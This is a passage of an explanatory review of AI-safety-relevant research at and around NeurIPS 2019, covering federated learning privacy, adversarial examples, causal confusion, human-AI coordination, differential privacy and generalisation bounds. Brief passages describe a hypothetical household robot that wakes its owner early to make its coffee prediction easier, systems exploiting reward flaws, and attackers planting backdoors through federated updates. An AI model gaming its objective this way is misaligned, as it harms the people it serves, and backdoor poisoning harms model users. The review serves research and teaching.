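Clearer language wouldn't settle every dispute, because people can understand each other perfectly and still disagree about what counts as safe. "Hard Choices in AI Safety" addressed this kind of disagreement in a Saturday talk at the Joint Workshop on AI for Social Good, which Bengio helped to organise. Its abstract treats the problem as one of vagueness (NeurIPS, 2019). Suppose a hospital can set a tumour detector to miss fewer cancers or to send fewer healthy people for biopsies. More testing would measure both kinds of error more accurately, but it wouldn't settle which setting is safer.

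The talk drew on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that people can compare two options even when neither is better and they aren't equally good. Such choices come up when developers design, train and deploy a system. The proposed answer was to give affected people ways to object at each stage, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's work on how democratic institutions gain knowledge. Objections would help developers find what they had overlooked, but they would still need a way to decide when two groups object to opposite things.

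### Why federated learning isn't private by itself

Federated learning trains one model across many devices or organisations while the raw data stay where they are. Interest in it was growing in 2019, partly because of new privacy laws in Europe, China and California. The workshop's organisers came from Google, the Chinese bank WeBank and two universities. They accepted 33 papers, with uses ranging from ranking suggestions in a web browser to learning from health records.

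In a typical round, a central server sends the current model to a sample of phones. Each phone trains its copy briefly on its own data and sends back the change in the model's parameters. The server averages the changes, with more weight for phones that have more data, and adds the average to the old parameters:

w_new = w_old + Σₖ (nₖ/n) Δₖ

Here phone k has nₖ of the n examples, and Δₖ is its change. If training on a phone with 100 messages raises a parameter by 0.4, and training on a phone with 300 messages raises it by 0.8, the server raises it by 0.7 before the next round starts.

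Federated learning runs into the problem Bengio raised when he quoted Bottou on shuffling, because the server can't shuffle data it doesn't have. If one person writes in Spanish and another writes mostly about football, their phones may push the parameters in opposite directions. Several accepted papers were about this problem.

The messages never leave the phone, but the changes to the model can reveal what they contain. Many language models have a separate set of input parameters for each word. Training on a message changes only the sets for the words it contains, so anyone who sees the change can tell which words the owner typed. A model that predicts y as w·x can also reveal its training data. After one training step on a single example with squared error, the change is proportional to (y − w·x)x, which is the private input x multiplied by a number. At least two of the papers listed by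 NeurIPS, *Gradient-Leaks* and *Quantification of the Leakage in Federated Learning*, studied leaks from federated learning.

Developers can add two protections. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect a computation's output, usually by adding random noise, which somewhat reduces accuracy. Secure aggregation uses cryptography so that the server sees only the sum of participants' changes. But an attacker can also take part and send a change that plants a backdoor, a hidden error triggered by a particular input. Other papers at the workshop covered backdoors and ways to detect abnormal participants. Detection is harder when secure aggregation hides individual changes from the server, which can make the model easier to sabotage.

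### The AI Safety Unconference

David Krueger, Orpheus Lummis and Gretchen Krueger organised an AI safety unconference alongside NeurIPS on Monday 9 December, from 10am to 6pm. An unconference is a meeting whose participants set the programme themselves, mostly through discussion groups. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, announced the event, which had also been held in 2018.

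The public record of the day has no attendance figure and no account of what people discussed. The alignment researchers Stuart Armstrong and Adam Gleave attended at least one of the first two unconferences, and Gleave particularly liked the small discussion groups. The next unconference that AI Safety Events (2023) lists was in 2022. It was free, private and limited to 100 people, and consisted of half-hour discussions, ten-minute talks and one-to-one meetings. The 2019 event was probably similar.

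### Was the subject growing?

Alignment had a bigger place on the official programme in 2017 than in 2019. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues ran a full-day workshop on the subject, *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*. The talks included Leike's *Learning Reward Functions*, Goodfellow's *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI* and Evans's *Machine Learning for Human Deliberative Judgment*. No workshop in 2019 had alignment as its main subject, and David Krueger, who co-organised the 2017 workshop, was by then running the unconference outside the programme. This doesn't prove that interest had fallen, because the chairs turned down 60 proposals in 2019 and one of those may have been about alignment.

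Security and ethics weren't new topics either. NeurIPS 2018 had a workshop on security in machine learning, which covered poisoned training data, adversarial examples and copying other people's models. It had another on ethical, social and governance issues, whose organisers thought there was more than two days' worth of material on ethics and fairness together. Federated learning is better evidence of growth. In 2018 the organisers of a workshop on machine learning for phones mentioned it as one area that needed more research, and a year later it had its own workshop.

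Other conferences also held safety workshops in 2019. *SafeAI Workshop* (2019), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risks, reports 22 papers at the AAAI conference in January. According to Krakovna's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019), about 100 people attended the Safe Machine Learning workshop in May at ICLR, a deep learning conference. This was the workshop's first edition, since ICLR had not hosted workshops on separate topics before.

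Krakovna and the other organisers wanted to bring together people working on current and long-term safety. Of the 35 accepted papers, 14 were about adversarial examples and only 5 about long-term safety or alignment. One of the five described a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee, and makes the prediction easier by waking the owner early. Panellists saw some overlap between the two kinds of work. For instance, a system that exploits a flaw in its reward function has in effect found an adversarial example for that function. But they warned that solutions to current problems might not work for alignment.

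The ICLR organisers counted fairness and privacy as parts of safety. All eight Vancouver workshops were about safety by that definition, but none was by the definition in *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*. The NeurIPS programmes are evidence that privacy grew as a topic between 2018 and 2019, but not that alignment did.

### What came next

For the 2020 meeting, NeurIPS required papers to include a statement of their broader impact, covering ethical questions and consequences for society. The requirement reached authors who would never have gone to an ethics workshop, although they could comply with a few vague sentences. In 2021 the organisers replaced the statement with questions in a checklist.

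Alignment returned to the official programme in 2022 with the ML Safety workshop, which also covered robustness and monitoring. Its organisers included Krakovna and Jacob Steinhardt, a co-organiser of the 2017 workshop. Researchers also kept meeting outside the programme. FAR AI's *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* reports 149 participants at a two-day meeting just before NeurIPS 2023, where Bengio gave the keynote.

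By 2025 some NeurIPS workshops covered much narrower safety subjects. One was on mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network computes its answers, and another was on preventing the misuse of generative AI in biology. The 2026 programme has twice as many workshops as the 2019 one, so safety's share has grown only if the number of safety workshops has more than doubled.

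## What did the safety-relevant papers find, and have the findings held up?

Five main-conference papers dealt with problems related to those in the workshops. NeurIPS lists two, on causal confusion and on generalisation bounds, among the few that received full talks. The paper on coordination between people and AI came from alignment researchers, and the other four came from researchers in adversarial robustness, robot learning, computer security and learning theory.

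### Learning from images with the wrong labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced adversarial examples to the data. Many researchers had explained them as flaws in a model, caused by overfitting or by the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that predicts the label, and some of those patterns are invisible to people and easy to change.

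They define a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is also non-robust if the average drops below zero once an attacker can make the worst possible small change δ to every image:

E[y·f(x)] > 0, but E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] < 0

To test whether real models rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random class for each training image, changed the pixels very slightly until an ordinary model classified the image as that class, and then gave it that label. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". To a person, the new training set looks like normal pictures with random labels. If the changes were only quirks of the first model, a new model trained on this set should do no better than guessing on normal, correctly labelled pictures. On CIFAR-10, which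 has small photographs in ten classes, the new model got 63.3% right.

The changes might also strengthen visible cat-like features a little, and the researcher Gabriel Goh found that this could account for a small amount of the accuracy. Another version of the experiment rules out this explanation by changing labels according to a fixed rule, so that every dog is labeled a cat, for instance. A model that learned from visible features would then call ordinary dogs cats. The table gives the percentage of normal test images that each model got right, including results for Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs.

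| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

Non-robust features don't explain every adversarial example, though. In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran built some that fooled one model but not others like it, and a new model couldn't learn to classify normal images from them. When Crawford and colleagues tried this, their new models scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. They also estimated how common such "bugs" are by checking whether attacks on one model affected four copies trained from different starting points. When the attacker could change each pixel by at most 3 out of 255, about 40% of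 successful attacks barely affected the copies. At a limit of 8, the share was 0.2%. The 2019 explanation therefore fits strong attacks much better than weak ones.

A related claim has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that contained mainly robust features, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a robust model. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, such a model classified 42.2% of images correctly under attacks with a limit of 3, compared with 3.7% for a standard model. At a limit of 8 it managed only 2.0%, far below the 61.6% achieved by adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images.

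In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether non-robust features should count as useful. On Tiny ImageNet, a model trained with labels on these features alone kept 64.5% of its usual accuracy, while a model that learned without labels, by comparing altered copies of images, kept only 7.4%. With robust features, the two models kept 88.0% and 77.5%. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. That seems fair, but they extracted the features from models trained with labels, and the 2019 claim was about such models.

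The finding also matters when there is no attacker. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues ran the random-label experiment on five sets of medical images. On tissue slides, the model trained on non-robust features got 59% right, compared with 11% for guessing. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on normal slides from 89% to 76%, but raised it from 25% to 46% on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted slides. The images were tiny and the corruptions artificial, so the trade-off could be quite different in a hospital. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can mislead standard models even on unaltered photographs.

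Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with one another. The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training removes non-robust features because they hurt performance under attack, and that this reduces superposition.

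### A car that waits for its own brake light

Suppose two networks learn to drive by copying recordings of a person. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives images of only the road. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first network can score well on the recordings by braking when the light is on. On the road, that network won't brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until the car is already braking.

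de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, used this example to explain how extra information can make a driver worse. Testing on more recordings doesn't reveal the mistake, because the light and the braking go together there too. The connection breaks only when the network takes over the driving. This is a distribution shift of the kind Bengio worried about, and the system's own actions cause it.

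De Haan and colleagues pointed to a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that also received the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't, but it drove worse. It covered a distance of 145, compared with 269 for the other network, and had 2.9 interventions compared with 1.3 and 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot, so the other two differences are stronger evidence. De Haan and colleagues then produced the effect deliberately in five simple control tasks and games by adding the previous action to the input. In Pong, for example, they showed a number representing that action in the corner of the screen. The networks that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations or failed completely.

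Their repair has two stages. With n input variables, each of which may or may not cause the expert's actions, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They write a set as a list G of ones and zeros, and train a single network f on randomly chosen sets:

action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

The symbol ⊙ means that the network receives the variables in X marked 1 and zeros in place of the rest. One network therefore contains a driving policy for every set of variables, including a policy that does not use the brake light.

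The second stage finds the right version of the driver by intervening. The program can let different versions act and use their total rewards to estimate the value of including each variable. Or it can ask the expert what to do in the situations where the versions disagree most. An expert who sees a clear road and a lit brake light would say to keep going, which shows that the light is not a reason to brake.

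On two simple control tasks, comparing rewards identified the correct causes within tens of attempts. On one of them, a one-legged hopping robot, a competing method needed about 1,500 attempts to do as well. Asking the expert questions worked on these tasks but not on the Atari games. The repair needs inputs that are already separate variables, so camera images have to be converted first. Comparing rewards also requires trying out systems that perform badly, which is acceptable in Pong but not in traffic. De Haan and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested the repair only in fairly simple, synthetic settings.

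Later researchers mostly accepted the diagnosis of causal confusion and looked for easier fixes. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the common case where a network copies the previous action, and needs only recorded demonstrations. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary the starting conditions to find misleading variables. Their method doesn't require asking an expert or using rewards, but they tested it on only two simple systems. *GABRIL* (2025) still describes causal confusion as a common problem, and uses records of where people look to guide the network's attention.

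Causal confusion can also affect systems that learn goals from people's judgements. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which programs learned a reward function from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. Causal confusion occurred even with large numbers of comparisons. Developers train chatbots on similar comparisons, but the robot results don't show how often the problem occurs in chatbots.

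### Cooking with a stranger

By 2019, agents trained through self-play, playing against copies of themselves, had beaten experts at Go and other games. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) asked whether self-play would also produce good partners for people. In their acknowledgements, they thank the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment group at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research.

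"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" argued that human mistakes help an agent in competition but hurt it in cooperation. In one competitive example, the agent chooses a move that guarantees 3 points and gets 7 when the person blunders. In a cooperative game, it chooses a move worth 8 if its partner also plays perfectly, but gets only 1 when the partner doesn't. An agent trained with copies of itself can also settle on habits that no person would guess.

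The test was a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, then plate and serve it. On a circular kitchen layout, self-play agents usually moved as if everyone would go round in the same direction. They kept colliding with a person coming the other way until the person stepped aside. In another kitchen, the agents used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one.

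Carroll and colleagues recorded 12 to 17 usable games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They used half the recordings to build a model of a human player, and trained a new agent to cooperate with it. They used the other half to build a separate simulated human for testing. Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the simulated human they struggled to match even a program that imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did much better. The test somewhat favoured this agent, though, since the simulated human probably resembled its training partner more than a real person would.

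Sixty people recruited online then each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but the analysis left out 41 games, many of them because people mainly got in the agent's way to see what it would do. With the uncooperative games included, its advantage remained significant over agents trained in a small population but narrowly missed significance over ordinary self-play (p = 0.06). People may also have narrowed the gap by adapting to the agents' habits, which the simulated human couldn't do.

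Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that training in a wide enough range of situations might make human data unnecessary. DJ Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind largely confirmed this in 2021, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained an agent with many self-play partners, including copies saved early in training that still played badly. The agent had to cope with its partners' different habits and frequent mistakes, and it worked better with people than an agent trained with a human model did. In *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (2022), Ma, Liu and colleagues also did without human data in a different task, by using a network design that relates the features of actions to what the agent observes.

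Plain self-play does produce poor partners, but training with varied partners can replace data from people. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) also varies the layouts. In its tests with a simulated human on five layouts, agents did better when the program chose training layouts by the score achieved rather than by how far that score fell short of the best possible.

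### Who loses accuracy to privacy

The limit that differential privacy sets on one person's influence has an exact form. For any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record, and any set R of possible results, the training procedure M must satisfy

P(M(d) in R) ≤ e^ε × P(M(d′) in R) + δ

A smaller ε gives more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) studied which groups lose accuracy when a model is trained with this protection. Omid Poursaeed, who ran one of the experiments, is also an author of the conference version.

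The usual training method computes a gradient for each example, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's error on that example. Private training multiplies each gradient g by min(1, C/‖g‖), which shortens any gradient longer than a limit C. This step, called clipping, limits how much one person can contribute. Private training then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients before updating the model, to hide what remains of each person's contribution.

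Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured the effect on handwritten digits, after cutting the number of 8s to 500 and leaving about 6,000 of each other digit. Rare examples tend to have long gradients because the model hasn't learned them yet. During private training, the average gradient length settled at about 11 for the common digits and about 110 for the 8s. Clipping with a limit of 1 reduces a gradient of length 11 to an eleventh of its length, and one of length 110 to less than a hundredth.

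The noise makes this worse. A batch of 256 images contains about 28 of each common digit but only two or three 8s. After clipping, each image contributes at most 1, so the total can reach about 28 for a common digit but only 2 or 3 for the 8s. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction, whatever the size of the group, so it can hide a small group's contribution almost as easily as an individual's.

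Adding differential privacy lowered the model's accuracy from 97% to 77% on 8s, but only from 99% to 98% on 2s. Clipping or noise alone left accuracy on 8s at 93%, so most of the loss came from combining them. This happened even though the privacy guarantee wasn't very strict, since ε was 6.23 and e^6.23 is about 500.

The paper found similar accuracy gaps for darker-skinned faces, tweets in African-American English and rare species. Some of these tests were artificial, since the darker-skinned faces came mainly from a different collection of photographs and most tweets had an added emoji that hinted at the answer. Group size didn't fully explain the gaps, as the private model did well on reptiles despite having relatively few pictures of them. In a test of federated learning, people with very small vocabularies got better predictions from the private model.

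Duplicating rare examples is a common way to help small groups, but it breaks the privacy calculation because each person whose data is copied has more influence than the calculation allows. Larger batches narrowed the accuracy gap but weakened privacy. Researchers have since designed training methods to address the problem, starting with *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020). *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) uses a later method by Esipova and colleagues, and measures unfairness as the difference in how much accuracy each group loses to privacy. By that measure, the 2019 digit model had a gap of 19 points, because accuracy fell by 20 points on the 8s and 1 point on the 2s. These methods aim to reduce the unequal loss, but developers have to look for it first because a good overall score can hide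 it.

### Generalisation bounds that promise nothing

Proofs about a model's accuracy, the subject of one of the Saturday workshops, often take the form of a generalisation bound. It guarantees that, for at least a fraction 1 − δ of possible training sets,

test error ≤ training error + B

If a model gets 1% of its training examples wrong and B is 3%, its error on new examples from the same distribution is at most 4%. If B is 100%, the guarantee is useless, because a model's error can never exceed 100%.

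The standard way to find B is uniform convergence, which means considering a whole class of models, not only the one that training produced, and making B at least as large as the biggest gap between test and training error for any model in the class. Deep networks can memorise random labels, so a class containing every possible network is far too broad. Researchers had therefore tried to narrow the class to networks that training would produce.

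In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) first checked how existing generalization bounds changed with the amount of training data. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, updating after every example. Test error fell roughly in proportion to m^−0.43, where m is the number of training examples, while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the error would fall by about 70%, but the bounds would grow more than sixfold.

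They then proved that narrowing the class doesn't always help. Their simplest example is a linear classifier whose inputs have a few dimensions that reveal the correct label and a huge number that contain only noise. In training, the classifier learns the signal but also memorises the noise in its examples. It gives each input a score, which is positive when its answer is right. The signal adds about 4 to every score, and on a training example the memorised noise adds about 32 more. The noise in a new example is unrelated to what the classifier memorised and adds almost nothing, so the score stays near 4 and the answer is still right.

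Reversing the noise in every training example while leaving the signal alone changes the scores to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. Yet the reversed dataset is just as likely as the original, because the noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small fraction of unlucky datasets, but it has to exclude the same ones for every classifier, and each classifier has its own bad dataset. So at least one classifier with almost zero test error still gets every example wrong on a dataset that wasn't excluded. B has to cover the gap between those two error rates, so it is close to 100% even if the class contains only accurate classifiers that training would produce.

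Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a neural network that learned to tell two nearby spheres apart in 1,000 dimensions. They suspect that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple overall but full of tiny irregularities near the training data, though this remains unproven.

The paper won the NeurIPS Outstanding New Directions Paper award. Its proof covers only particular examples and bounds that limit the gap in both directions, but AIhub's *NeurIPS outstanding paper awards* (2020) went further, concluding that existing tools will not explain why deep networks work. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that the proof doesn't contradict classical theory, which concerns whether a problem is learnable whatever the data distribution, not why a particular algorithm succeeds on a particular distribution.

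The proof still stands, but it doesn't show whether uniform convergence works with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, which penalises large parameters during training. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a longer treatment of the argument, repeats this caveat. Developers often train large networks with weight decay, so the result doesn't settle the question for current systems.
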